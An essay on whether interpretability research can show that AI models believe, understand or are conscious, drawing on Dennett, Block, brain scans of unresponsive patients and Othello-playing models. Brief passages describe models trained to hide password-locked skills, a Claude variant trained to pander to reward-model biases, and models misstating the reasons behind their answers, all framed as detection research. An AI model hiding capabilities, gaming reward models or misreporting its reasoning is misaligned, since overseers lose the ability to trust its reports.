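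Clouseau's reasoning is still a difficulty for this defence. A functional theory might well include the claim that one belief can be at work while another is idle, since that is a claim about what beliefs do. We could try to test this by telling Clouseau that the hotel was open after all. If he withdraws his accusation, he was presumably relying on the hotel. If he stands by it, he may have been relying on the train all along or may have only just fallen back on it, and we can't tell which from his behaviour. Either there is a further fact about what went on in his head, or our talk of someone's "real reason" is less definite than it sounds. Someone who shares Jackson and Pettit's view could accept the second option and still hold that Clouseau has beliefs.

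The mechanism matters even less on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view. Taking what he called the intentional stance towards something means working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, then predicting that it will act accordingly. A chess player does this when she expects a computer to protect its queen, even if she knows nothing about its program. For Dennett, roughly, anything whose behaviour we can usefully explain and predict this way has beliefs and desires. He was willing to include the chess computer, "gladly paying the price of a few recalcitrant intuitions", in a phrase that *Three frameworks for AI mentality* quotes.

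Dennett denied that this makes beliefs a convenient fiction, because he thought the intentional stance works by picking out real patterns. He imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from the movements of particles, including that a stockbroker was about to pick up the telephone and make certain sounds. But the stockbroker could have placed the same order in many other ways, and Martians who did not know that he wanted to buy shares would not see what these ways had in common.

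On this view, an interpretability finding could still change someone's mind about what an AI model believes, but only by changing what she expects the model to do. For example, a researcher might discover that a model answers medical questions using a shortcut that will fail with rare diseases. Critics doubt that behaviour alone could settle what a model believes. Their best-known counterexample is Ned Block's imagined machine, which looks up every reply in a giant table.

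### Deep and shallow concepts

Ramsey and colleagues meant their argument to cover desires, hopes and fears as well as beliefs. Henry Shevlin, the philosopher who wrote *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, thinks some mental concepts depend on inner mechanisms much more than others do.

Shevlin distinguishes deep from shallow mental concepts using three levels of description, which he takes from the vision scientist David Marr. To describe how people sense temperature, we could say that the system's purpose is to detect whether it is too hot or too cold. We could describe the procedure, which compares signals from warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive sensors. Or we could describe the nerves and brain regions that carry out the procedure. A mental concept is deep if whether it applies depends heavily on the procedure or the physical parts, and shallow if it depends little on either, though the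 difference is a matter of degree.

Shevlin's main example is mental imagery. By some estimates, about 4 percent of people have aphantasia, meaning they report little or no ability to picture things in their minds. They still do well on tasks for which other people use mental pictures, such as working out how an object would look if it were rotated, though they tend to be slower but more accurate. We say that they do these tasks without mental imagery, not that they have a different kind of it. Shevlin concludes that "mental imagery" refers to a particular way of doing such tasks, one that uses the brain's machinery for seeing. He cites evidence that people with aphantasia use visual networks less than others do.

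One might object that people with aphantasia lack imagery because they have no conscious pictures, whatever their visual networks are doing. Shevlin replies that this would make "unconscious mental imagery" a contradiction in terms, yet philosophers actively debate whether it exists. That debate is good evidence of how specialists use the phrase, but weaker evidence of how everyone else does. Aphantasia is also defined by what people report. If a scan showed ordinary visual activity in a woman who insisted that she had never pictured anything, it isn't obvious that we should tell her she was wrong. The example therefore gives more support to the idea that the concept of imagery covers more than conscious experience than to the idea that scans should overrule reports.

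Shevlin treats nausea, orgasm, pain and emotion as deep, because he thinks they depend on specific bodily functions and brain networks. He treats belief, desire and intention as shallow. If a friend has avoided meat for years and campaigns against animal farming, we say she believes eating meat is wrong without knowing anything about the state of her neurons. He also asks us to imagine meeting aliens with an advanced industrial civilisation and bodies very unlike ours. They might feel nothing like hunger or pain, but we could hardly make sense of what they did without attributing beliefs and desires to them. A study Shevlin cites provides some evidence that the public draws a similar line, since people readily attributed intentions to corporations but denied that corporations could feel pain.

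Philosophers disagree about where each of these concepts belongs:

| Concept | Shevlin's view | A contrary view |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and desire | Relatively shallow | Jerry Fodor thought they require inner representations with a structure like that of sentences |
| Mental imagery | Deep, because it requires a particular mechanism | It is a matter of conscious experience, whatever the mechanism |
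| Pain | Deep, because it depends on specialised brain networks | Putnam argued that creatures with very different brains could be in pain |
| Consciousness | He leaves it aside | Some philosophers tie it to biology, others to the way a system is organised |

Fodor's view of belief would give interpretability research the largest role. He held that a thinker's representations are built from parts that can be recombined, so anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. On this view, a system that lacked such representations would have no beliefs, even if it behaved much like a believer. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, by contrast, attribute beliefs and much else to language models based on what the models do.

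Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum also give a deep account of belief, but theirs builds in facts about human psychology. They hold, for example, that evidence against a belief makes the believer feel bad, and that beliefs tend to grow stronger if left alone. Shevlin thinks language models are unlikely to meet such conditions, but he points out that whether they have beliefs depends on what we want to explain. Vertebrates and insects detect light with different types of cell. A biologist studying vertebrate vision would include the vertebrate type in her account, while one studying vision in all animals would not. Similarly, a psychologist who wants to know what human beliefs are could find that models have none, while someone studying intelligent systems in general might find a broader kind of belief that covers both humans and models.

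Putnam, who argued that hidden structure determines what counts as gold, argued in the 1960s that pain is not a particular state of the brain, since an octopus could presumably be in pain too. He thought pain was a matter of how a creature is organised. A concept can therefore depend on something's inner workings without depending on what it is made of. If pain is like this, running on silicon would not by itself rule out an AI model being in pain, but researchers would have to look inside the model to find out whether it was organised in the right way.

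Shevlin grants that the difference between deep and shallow concepts is largely a matter of what words happen to mean, as with "swim" and "fly". This limits what we can conclude from the difference. If researchers found that a model solves rotation problems without anything like the human visual machinery, they would have discovered something about the model that is true whichever word English speakers use for what it does.

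Shevlin suggests that we stop treating belief as all or nothing. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they don't adjust the rest of what they think about the world to fit. Some philosophers regard such a state as halfway between belief and imagination. We could ask how far any state responds to evidence, how freely it leads to further conclusions and how much emotion it carries. An AI model might score high on one of these and low on another, and researchers could study each without first agreeing on what counts as belief.

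### Patients who follow instructions in a brain scanner

Doctors sometimes trust evidence from inside the head over a patient's behaviour. After a severe brain injury, some patients open their eyes but show no sign of awareness, a condition long known as the vegetative state. Doctors diagnose it at the bedside, largely by checking whether the patient responds to commands, for example by moving a hand. The review *Can she hear me?* notes that physical movement was traditionally the only reliable stand-in for the mental abilities doctors wanted to assess.

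*Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (Owen et al., 2006) reports on one patient, a 23-year-old woman injured in a traffic accident. While scanning her brain, Owen and colleagues asked her to imagine playing tennis and, at other times, walking through the rooms of her home. Each instruction produced activity in the same regions as in healthy volunteers. Critics suggested that the words alone might have triggered an automatic response. Owen and colleagues replied that the activity had lasted for the full 30 seconds of each task, until they told her to rest.

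As *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* explains, the test compares changes in blood oxygen in the patient's brain with those in a group of healthy volunteers who received the same commands. The review distinguishes patients who pass this test from those whose brains process language without evidence that they do so consciously.

In 2010 Monti and colleagues reported that 5 of 54 patients could change their brain activity on request. Doctors re-examined these five at the bedside and found some sign of awareness in three. One patient also answered yes-or-no questions in the scanner by choosing which scene to imagine, although nobody could communicate with him at the bedside.

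*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study so far. Six centres in several countries tested 353 adults between 2006 and 2023. They used functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen, or EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp, and about a third of the patients had both. Of the 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands, 60 (25 percent) responded on at least one of the tests. But the tests detected no response in 69 (62 percent) of the 112 patients who did respond visibly.

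| Diagnosis at the bedside | Patients | Responded on a brain test |
|---|---|---|
| Coma or vegetative state | 140 | 28 (20%) |
| Minimally conscious, no visible response to commands | 101 | 32 (32%) |
| Minimally conscious, with commands followed or intelligible speech | 77 | 26 (34%) |
| Recovered beyond the minimally conscious state | 35 | 17 (49%) |

Patients in the last group could use everyday objects or correctly answer simple questions about their situation, but the brain tests still missed about half of them. Individual centres detected hidden responses in anywhere from 2 to 45 percent of their patients. Bodien and colleagues found that MRI and EEG results agreed hardly more often than they would by chance. They suggest that patients' awareness may fluctuate from one session to the next, or that the two methods measure different things.

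### Why doctors trust a positive result

Despite this record, these tests can overrule a bedside examination because they are much better at confirming an ability than at ruling it out. Bodien and colleagues describe the analysis as deliberately strict, with statistical thresholds set to keep false alarms rare even if that means missing real responses. To pass, a patient also has to understand the instruction, remember it and keep up the task for minutes, which is unlikely to happen by accident. So a positive result is good evidence that a silent patient can follow commands, but we can conclude little from a negative one.

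The tests' authority depends above all on calibration, which means trying them on people whose answers researchers already know. Before testing patients, the centres tried their methods on healthy volunteers, who can understand the instructions and say afterwards whether they followed them. In these trials of 5 to 16 volunteers each, the tests detected a response in 70 to 100 percent of participants. Without the volunteers, researchers would not have known how to interpret activity in a patient's motor areas.

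Calibration on healthy people would be of little use without reason to think that patients' brains work similarly. A patient has the same kind of brain as a volunteer, and before the injury she could presumably have done the same task. Doctors can also explain why her behaviour is misleading, since an injury may leave her able to understand a request but unable to move. Later evidence also supports this. Bodien and colleagues cite studies in which patients with hidden responses recovered faster and were doing better a year after the injury.

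The scans have not changed what anyone means by following a command. A patient who imagines tennis when asked, and stops when asked, follows commands just as a patient who squeezes a doctor's hand on request does, though only a scanner can detect it. Someone who shares Dennett's view could readily accept the result, because it reveals a pattern that the injury had hidden. Doctors' trust in the scans is therefore epistemic deference, and it doesn't show that "aware" or "understands" is like "gold", a word whose correct use ultimately depends on a hidden structure.

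### Is there anything like a healthy volunteer among AI models?

There doesn't seem to be any finding about what goes on inside an AI model that would tell us whether the word "conscious" applies to it. Babic and Wilson (2026), in *The Problem of Other AI Minds*, start from John Stuart Mill's argument, which infers that other people have feelings from the fact that they have bodies like his and behave as he does when he has feelings. They accept that this reasoning can work for other people and for some animals. But an AI model has no body like ours, and it may run on many machines at once. No part of that hardware is known to be connected with consciousness in the way that parts of the brain are.

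An AI system's conversation is like ours, but developers designed it to be. Babic and Wilson compare this to discovering that a hidden puppeteer was producing someone's behaviour, which would then no longer be evidence of feelings. They conclude that we probably can't establish whether today's AI systems are conscious, but they don't conclude that the systems aren't. If Babic and Wilson are right, researchers have no model they know to be conscious, so they can't calibrate a test against one.

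The prospects are much better for capabilities. Researchers can train a model to use a skill only when the prompt contains a password. They then know the model has the skill even when its answers don't show it, much as doctors know that a healthy volunteer can imagine playing tennis while lying still. They can apply an internal test without the password and count how often it detects the skill. They can also apply the test to similar models that never learned the skill and count how often it gives a false alarm.

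Beliefs and goals fall somewhere in between. The Claude variant that Anthropic trained to pander to the biases of reward models resembles a volunteer, because researchers knew about the tendency before they looked for it inside the model. But they knew only how they had trained the model and how it behaved. Someone who agrees with Fodor that a goal requires a certain inner structure could reasonably ask how they knew that the model had a goal at all, though someone who agrees with Dennett would not doubt it.

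A planted tendency may also be easier to find than one that develops unnoticed during ordinary training. The brain tests became much less sensitive when researchers moved from healthy volunteers to the people they wanted to help. The tests detected at least 70 percent of the volunteers in the earlier trials, but only 38 percent of injured patients who were visibly following commands. An internal test that works on every model with a planted goal could likewise be less accurate on models whose goals developed during ordinary training.

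## Can looking inside a model show whether it understands?

If a chatbot answered every question about fractions as well as a good teacher, most people would say it understands fractions. Some philosophers think good answers can't be enough, because it also matters how the chatbot produces them. If they are right, interpretability researchers can look for evidence that someone who sees only the answers would miss. The best-known argument for their view is about a hypothetical machine.

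### A machine that looks up every reply

The machine comes from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one person always replies sensibly. The list is finite because English has a limited number of words and people can type only so fast. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

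This machine could talk sensibly about anything for an hour. Block thinks it would still have "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of it beforehand. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it. By intelligence he means the possession of thought or reason, but the argument works for understanding too, since someone who had memorised enough replies in Chinese could hold a conversation without understanding any of it.

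Block denies that he is giving "intelligent" a new meaning. He describes Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in the game against the other. Once we learn this, we stop treating Jones's play as a sign of talent. Block also appeals to Putnam's point about words like "gold", that a thing can pass all the usual tests for a kind and still not belong to it.

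Chemists can say what gold is, but Block claims only that some kinds of processing rule intelligence out. If we met Martians who traded with us and wrote for our journals, he thinks it would be chauvinistic to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently from ours. His machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, but he admits he can't say much about what that richness is. So his argument could justify rejecting a system after looking inside it, but it doesn't tell us what we would have to find to conclude that a system understands.

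Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine isn't intelligent, but argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. He compares it to a man who woos a woman with romantic lines that a friend is whispering to him. The man is reciting rather than speaking for himself. But the woman could hardly tell without finding out where the words came from, and Block could reply that their source is a fact about the process.

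### Why nobody could build the machine

GPT-2, an early language model, chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 50,000. A passage of 100 tokens, roughly a paragraph, therefore has 50,000¹⁰⁰ or about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible versions, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Most of these strings are gibberish, and a programmer could leave many of them out. Block describes a smaller version of the machine that stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge types half of the 100 tokens, only those 50 multiply the possibilities, which reduces the total to about 10²³⁵. That is still far too many to store, and it covers only a paragraph. For an hour's conversation, Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

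He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. His opponents claim that "intelligence" means the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. A single conceivable exception refutes a claim about meaning, even if the laws of physics rule that exception out.

The reply works against a definition, but it doesn't help someone who doubts that an actual chatbot understands what it talks about. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 117 million weights, and even the largest models today have far fewer than 10²³⁵. If a model talks sensibly about whatever its testers bring up, we know without looking inside that it isn't looking up whole conversations. As the range of sensible replies widens, a system of limited size has fewer ways to produce them. Because Block's machine couldn't be built, behaviour is therefore better evidence about process than his story suggests.

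Some of Block's opponents wanted to build this limit into the definition, so that a system counts as intelligent only if it replies sensibly without an explosive search. Dennett told Block that he accepted such a definition. Block answered that they had conceded his point, because a limit on search is a condition on what happens inside the system. This is a fair answer to anyone who changes the definition, but someone could instead keep the original definition and treat a model's limited size as evidence that the model meets it without such a search.

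A language model could still be a mixture of memory and tricks. Block mentions a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it could ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Block suggests that a machine with some stored conversations and a set of such tricks might do as well as most people. A far larger mixture of the same sort could be convincing on nearly everything we think to ask.

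In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) argues that stored patterns can't fully explain how these models perform. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't contain the answer to 13 × 12, and a model that relied on stored patterns should likewise fail on unfamiliar inputs. Yetman cites an experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022), who showed a GPT model 60 examples of numerical colour codes with their names and then asked it to name codes from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent when the researchers had paired codes and names at random.

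The model could have read the correct pairs on the internet, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the whole colour space. This gave every code a wrong name but kept the distances and directions between colours the same. The model scored 36 percent. It is unlikely to have seen these pairs before, so it seems to have used the relations between the colours. Its score falls well short of mastery, but the marking was strict enough to reject "wine" when the answer was "dark red".

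Tests like this can count against memorisation without showing what a model does instead. Yetman imagines Maha, who is driving home when her partner asks her to fetch the children from school, a trip she has never made from where she is. If she gets there, we still wouldn't know whether she used a map, tried every street, or followed a rule that happens to work in her neighbourhood, such as taking every second right turn.

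### Was GPT-4 showing "sparks" of intelligence?

In 2023 Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper on OpenAI's new model GPT-4. They gave the model unusual tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and other fields, and borrowed ideas from psychologists who study human intelligence. They judged that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence. In one conversation about mathematics they saw "profound understanding", despite a mistake in a formula. They acknowledged that their approach was somewhat subjective and informal.

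Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, objects to the method more than to the conclusion. When a child correctly points to where someone else wrongly believes the cookies are, we conclude that the child is reasoning about that person's belief, partly because we know that children's brains are much like adults' and that adults solve such problems by thinking. We know nothing comparable about a language model, which was trained on a large part of the internet and runs on silicon. Grzankowski accepts that a machine could be intelligent in a way quite unlike ours, and denies only that a test good enough for children is therefore good enough for a model.

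Grzankowski also worries about mimicry. A horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, until investigators discovered that he did well only when the questioner knew the answer. The horse was reading people's faces and movements. Grzankowski grants that the investigators needed only to observe the horse's behaviour more carefully, and that Bubeck and colleagues were careful too, since they tested GPT-4 on new tasks it couldn't have memorised. But he thinks even a flexible performer may be a mimic.

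Grzankowski's example is an octopus invented by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. It taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the statistical patterns in two castaways' messages, then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. The octopus adapts to new messages, yet it has no idea what a coconut is. According to Grzankowski, a thinker has to handle symbols at least partly because of what they mean, and the octopus lacks this sensitivity to meaning.

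It is hard to see how a meaning could cause anything inside a machine, and Grzankowski borrows an answer from the philosopher Fred Dretske. An animal might have an internal state that reliably occurs when fruit hangs overhead. If it sometimes reaches up in that state and gets fed, it learns to reach whenever the state occurs, because the state coincides with fruit. On Dretske's theory, the state now represents fruit, and this explains why it makes the animal reach. A thermostat's metal strip also responds reliably to temperature, but an engineer gave it its job. A language model acquires its internal states through training, so Grzankowski thinks they could come to have meaning in the way the animal's state does.

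He then applies this standard to two findings. Given a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the milk to", GPT-2's smallest version continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2022) traced how it does so. Some parts of the model detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name. Grzankowski calls this a dumb process. The model does not use the fact that John is doing the giving, or that people rarely give things to themselves.

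Grzankowski's verdict seems right for this procedure, but it depends on a view about what competence with the verb "give" requires, as well as on the tracing. Knowing the procedure also lets us predict where it should fail. If the sentence also mentions that Mary sat down for a rest, both names occur twice and the procedure has no name left to copy, while any competent reader still answers "Mary". A tester could try this without looking inside the model, but would be unlikely to think of it. Grzankowski's other finding, which he considers a real spark of intelligence, comes from a model that plays a board game.

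### A model that keeps track of a board it has never seen

Othello is a two-player game played on a board of 64 squares. A player must place each disc so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of her own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can recolour discs in several directions, so it takes some work to tell from a list of moves who holds which square.

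In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li and colleagues trained a small GPT model on millions of Othello games. Each game was a list of moves, such as E3, D3, C5, and nobody gave the model the rules or told it there was a board. At its best, the model proposed a legal next move 99.99 percent of the time. The researchers then trained a copy without the games that begin with one of the possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Yetman reports that the copy still chose legal moves 99.98 percent of the time on the full range of games, so it can't have been repeating memorised sequences.

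Like Maha's arrival at the school, this success doesn't show how the model did it. Li and colleagues therefore trained probes to work out from the model's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. They began with linear probes, which multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and a constant, and base their answer on how high the total is. These probes made many errors, but when the researchers used small neural networks instead, the error rate fell to as little as 1.7 percent.

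A sceptic can still doubt that the model represents the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, gives the example of a climate model. Someone with the right background knowledge could train a classifier to find jet streams in the model's numbers, even though the model has no variable for them. We wouldn't say that the model understands jet streams. A probe that is itself a neural network might likewise be doing much of the reconstruction of the board.

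Li and colleagues answered part of this doubt by changing the model's activations in the middle of a game so that one disc would appear to have the other colour. The model then proposed moves that were legal on the altered board, including some that were illegal on the real one. Li compares the model to a crow that listens to people calling out their moves and begins to call out legal moves itself. The players find seeds near its perch laid out like the board, and when they rearrange the seeds, the crow's next call fits the new layout.

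Later in 2023 Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg explained why the linear probes had failed. The model sorts discs into "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of whoever moves next, rather than into black and white. When it is black's turn, the black discs are "mine", and one move later the same discs are "yours", so no fixed set of weights can pick out black discs throughout a game. A more complex probe can, because it can combine "mine" with information about whose turn it is. With the new categories, linear probes read every square almost perfectly, and the researchers could change the model's moves by editing its representation of the board in these terms.

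The model's categories suit its task better than the researchers' first choice did, because the legality of a move depends on whose turn it is, not on colour as such. The episode also shows that negative results can mislead. A tester who stopped after the first linear probes might have reported that the model had no simple representation of the board, when the probes had tested for the wrong categories.

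Yetman proposes four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about the thing, the system must be able to use that information, using it must enable the system to behave reliably in ways related to the thing, and the state must be part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour. Information can be present without being used, as when the owner of a street map of Toronto only uses it to mop up milk. This helps explain why the interventions matter. The probes show that the model's activations carry information about the board, but only the interventions show that the model uses it to choose moves.

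Other evidence is weaker. When Beckmann and Queloz plotted the directions that the linear probes had found, the squares were arranged roughly in rows and columns, like a board. But Li and colleagues had seen a fainter version of this pattern in probes trained on scrambled data, so the method may produce some of it. Beckmann and Queloz also didn't test whether the model uses the layout.

Nanda and colleagues also noticed that the model seemed to depend less on its picture of the board in the last few moves of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are then good enough. Lin and colleagues (2024) found many narrow rules at work, including one that updates certain squares only if someone plays A4 while particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Some units track how far the game has gone and favour moves that are common late on, such as moves at the edge. The model may build its picture of the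 board out of many such rules. The picture would be just as useful for choosing moves, but messier than the comparison with the crow's neat arrangement of seeds suggests.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), by Yuan and Søgaard, repeated the work with larger and more recent language models. The models differ in design but developed very similar internal representations of the board, so the original result is unlikely to have been an accident of one small network. The finding doesn't show how well language models keep track of the world outside the game, which isn't confined to a fixed number of squares and has no complete written record of its changes.

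### Three levels of understanding

Grzankowski counts the internal board as a spark of intelligence because it fits Dretske's theory. Beckmann and Queloz offer a fuller theory, this one about understanding. They start from the idea, shared by many philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. They then distinguish three levels of understanding according to what a model connects.

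| Level | What the model connects | Structure inside the model | Main example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions and appearances of one thing | A feature | The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet |
| State of the world | Things and the facts that happen to be true of them | Links between features, which may change as events unfold | The board in the Othello model |
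| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | A circuit that carries out the rule | A small network that learned a general method for sums on a clock face |

The Golden Gate Bridge feature activates for the bridge's name, for descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", for the same descriptions in other languages and for photographs. A feature for bridges in general would do this too, so researchers at Anthropic checked that this one activated most strongly only for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude what its physical form was, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model has something that works like a concept, because a single internal pattern unites many appearances of the bridge and influences what the model writes.

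Knowing facts about the bridge also requires linking the bridge feature to other features. Certain layers of a language model can make these links through their weights. When the bridge feature is active, these layers add activity in the directions for "in San Francisco" and "opened in 1937". These links are fixed once training ends. Beckmann and Queloz treat the Othello model as the more impressive case because it has to update its representation of the board after every move.

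The highest level requires a rule that replaces a list of cases. Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish rules that a model learns in training from rules that it works out on the spot. They thought language models were weaker at working out rules on the spot, because the models struggled with ARC puzzles, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Later models, such as OpenAI's o3, have done far better on the original version of the test, so that evidence is out of date. But by Beckmann and Queloz's standard, a high score doesn't show that a model has grasped the rules. Researchers would also need to find some structure that the model builds while it works on a puzzle.

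### What the experiments leave to the theory

Beckmann and Queloz maintain that these findings undermine the view that language models merely imitate, but "only once those findings are integrated within a theoretical account of understanding". This condition is sensible, and it means the findings alone don't settle whether a model understands. An experiment can show that one feature responds to many descriptions of a bridge and changes what the model writes, but we need a theory to conclude that such a feature amounts to understanding of a basic kind. Someone who thinks that understanding what a bridge is requires having seen or crossed one could accept all of Anthropic's measurements and still reject that conclusion.

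Chemistry also needed theory before anyone could say that gold is the element with 79 protons, but chemists could examine samples that everyone agreed were gold and find out what they had in common. The agreed examples of understanding are people, yet Beckmann and Queloz take their three levels from philosophers' accounts of human understanding, not from structures that neuroscientists have found in people who understand something. So a reader has good reason to defer to researchers about whether a model contains a certain circuit, but less reason to defer to them about whether having that circuit is what "understanding" means, because that claim relies on a philosophical theory she can assess for herself.

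Even a reader who accepts the theory will find it hard to judge whether a whole model understands. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of sophisticated and crude mechanisms that work side by side. One of their examples is Claude 3.5 Haiku's two-path method of adding 36 and 59. They compare a model's output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and seldom consult each other.

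A sound reasoning mechanism doesn't always determine a model's answer. Researchers have found a circuit that correctly follows the logical form of an argument, regardless of its subject. Yet the model is less likely to accept a valid argument that all apples are "vegetations" and all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions, than an equally valid one about apples and fruit. Other mechanisms respond to the absurd content and outweigh the circuit. We could say that the model understands this form of argument but often fails to apply it, as people do, or that a model so easily distracted doesn't really understand it. The theory specifies which mechanisms are of the right kind, but not how much they must influence the model's answers for it to count as understanding.

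Merullo and colleagues (2025) separated some of these mechanisms by finding and removing weights that matter only for a few inputs. The model became much worse at reciting text word for word and at answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given. This supports the idea that memorised material and more general methods exist side by side in the same model. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that success across a wide range of tasks can't show which of the two a model is using, and that we should trust its answers less than those of a person who relies on a few general principles.

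### Predicting orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts well has also learned the principle behind its predictions. They trained a model on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict very accurately where the planets would go next. In Newton's theory, these paths follow from one law, which gives the force between two bodies as *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

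The researchers then gave the model a little extra training in predicting the forces on the planets. This should have been easy for a model that already used Newton's law, but the model's predictions were poor. The formulas that the researchers fitted to these predictions made no physical sense and changed from one group of solar systems to another. The model seemed to have learned different shortcuts for different cases.

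Vafa and colleagues compare this with the history of astronomy. Kepler accurately described the paths of the planets decades before Newton explained them, and he surely understood something about orbits. In Beckmann and Queloz's terms, the model may have reached the second level but not the third. It may also have learned something closer to the law that the extra training did not draw on, so the result is strong evidence about what the model can readily apply but weaker evidence about everything it has learned.

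The study also returned to Othello. After extra training to report the board, a model often got some of the squares wrong, but its mistaken board allowed the same next moves as the real one. This suggests that the model carries over to a new task mainly what it needs for finding legal moves. The earlier probes and interventions had shown that such models contain a detailed board and use it to play. These results are compatible because a model may use information for the task it was trained on but not when it learns another. The Othello model understands the game if that means having an internal board that guides its moves, but the evidence is much less favourable if understanding means being able to use its knowledge of the board for a new purpose. Vafa and colleagues obtained that less favourable evidence without examining the model's activations.

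## Can looking inside a model show what it believes or intends?

Researchers who look for beliefs inside AI models mostly use the same method. They list the features a belief should have, such as being mostly true and guiding what the believer does, and then search the model for an internal state with those features. If they find one, they conclude that the model has beliefs. They can use the same method for desires and intentions, with a different list for each.

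Friedman and Duede, who criticise the method, say it requires a model's state to fit exactly one attitude's list of features. If a state fitted the lists for belief and another attitude equally well, finding it wouldn't show which attitude the model had. The lists come from philosophers and everyday talk, while experiments can show only whether a model's states have the listed features.

### A log of a model's thoughts

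Chalmers calls research of this kind propositional interpretability. He thinks its central challenge is thought logging, or building a system that records an AI's important beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. His sample log for a chess program has four entries: the goal of winning the game, a judgement with a confidence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. He expects the work to take decades.

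Keeping a log like this doesn't require assuming that the program has a mind. Chalmers points out that a thermostat represents one temperature and aims at another, and he is willing to log "goals" and "models" in this minimal sense. Whether any of them are genuine desires or beliefs is a separate question.

A complete log of a model's attitudes may be impossible, because anyone who believes it is raining arguably also believes that either it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, or only the most significant ones.

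A harder problem to overcome is that many methods find only what researchers are already looking for. In 2022 Meng and colleagues looked for where the model GPT-J stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They gave it the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and scrambled the activations for the tower's name, so that the model no longer answered "Paris". They then restored the original activations a few at a time and found that some in a middle layer were especially important for bringing the answer back. After they adjusted that layer, the model said the tower was in Rome and advised people who wanted to see it to fly there.

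Ramsey and colleagues doubted that a network could store facts as separate items. This experiment answers them better than swapping "Texas" for "California" during a single run, because it changes what the model has stored. But Chalmers cites later tests in which the change was fragile. Given the words "Rome has a tower called", the edited model didn't name the Eiffel Tower, though someone who believed it was in Rome easily could. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, more modestly takes such edits as preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge. A system can have tacit knowledge without storing an explicit statement, but giving the right answers isn't enough, because some structure inside the system has to produce them.

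For a thought log, researchers would have to repeat this procedure for every fact. Sparse autoencoders don't need anyone to specify the features in advance, but they are better at finding concepts, such as "Australia" and "hot", than the thought that Australia is hot. Feng and colleagues (2024) made some progress by training one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to match the names to the countries. They could combine the probes' outputs into statements such as "Greg lives in Italy", but only for the kinds of fact they had prepared for. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), describe a more flexible method called activation oracles, which are language models that other researchers have trained to answer questions about a model's activations in plain language. An oracle can answer questions that nobody planned for, but researchers still need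 an independent way to check its answers.

It is difficult to tell what a model believes or intends by looking inside it, because researchers rarely know the right answers. Chalmers calls this the problem of ground truth. With a model that plays Othello, they can check their findings against the board. To train a probe on ordinary statements, they must already know which ones are true. They don't have even that kind of known answer for a model's goals, so most of this work is about belief.

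The reasoning that many models write out before answering may be an inaccurate and incomplete thought log, even though it consists of sentences and often mentions goals. Chalmers cites evidence that models often misstate the reasons for their answers, and he expects written reasoning to leave out important attitudes as well.

Even perfect knowledge of a model's activations might not be enough to tell what it believes. If Putnam is right that people on Earth and Twin Earth mean different liquids by "water", two models, one on each planet, could be identical inside and still have different beliefs. Chalmers thinks we could usually avoid the problem, with little loss, by using a description such as "the clear liquid around here" in a log of the model's beliefs.

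### Four standards for a belief

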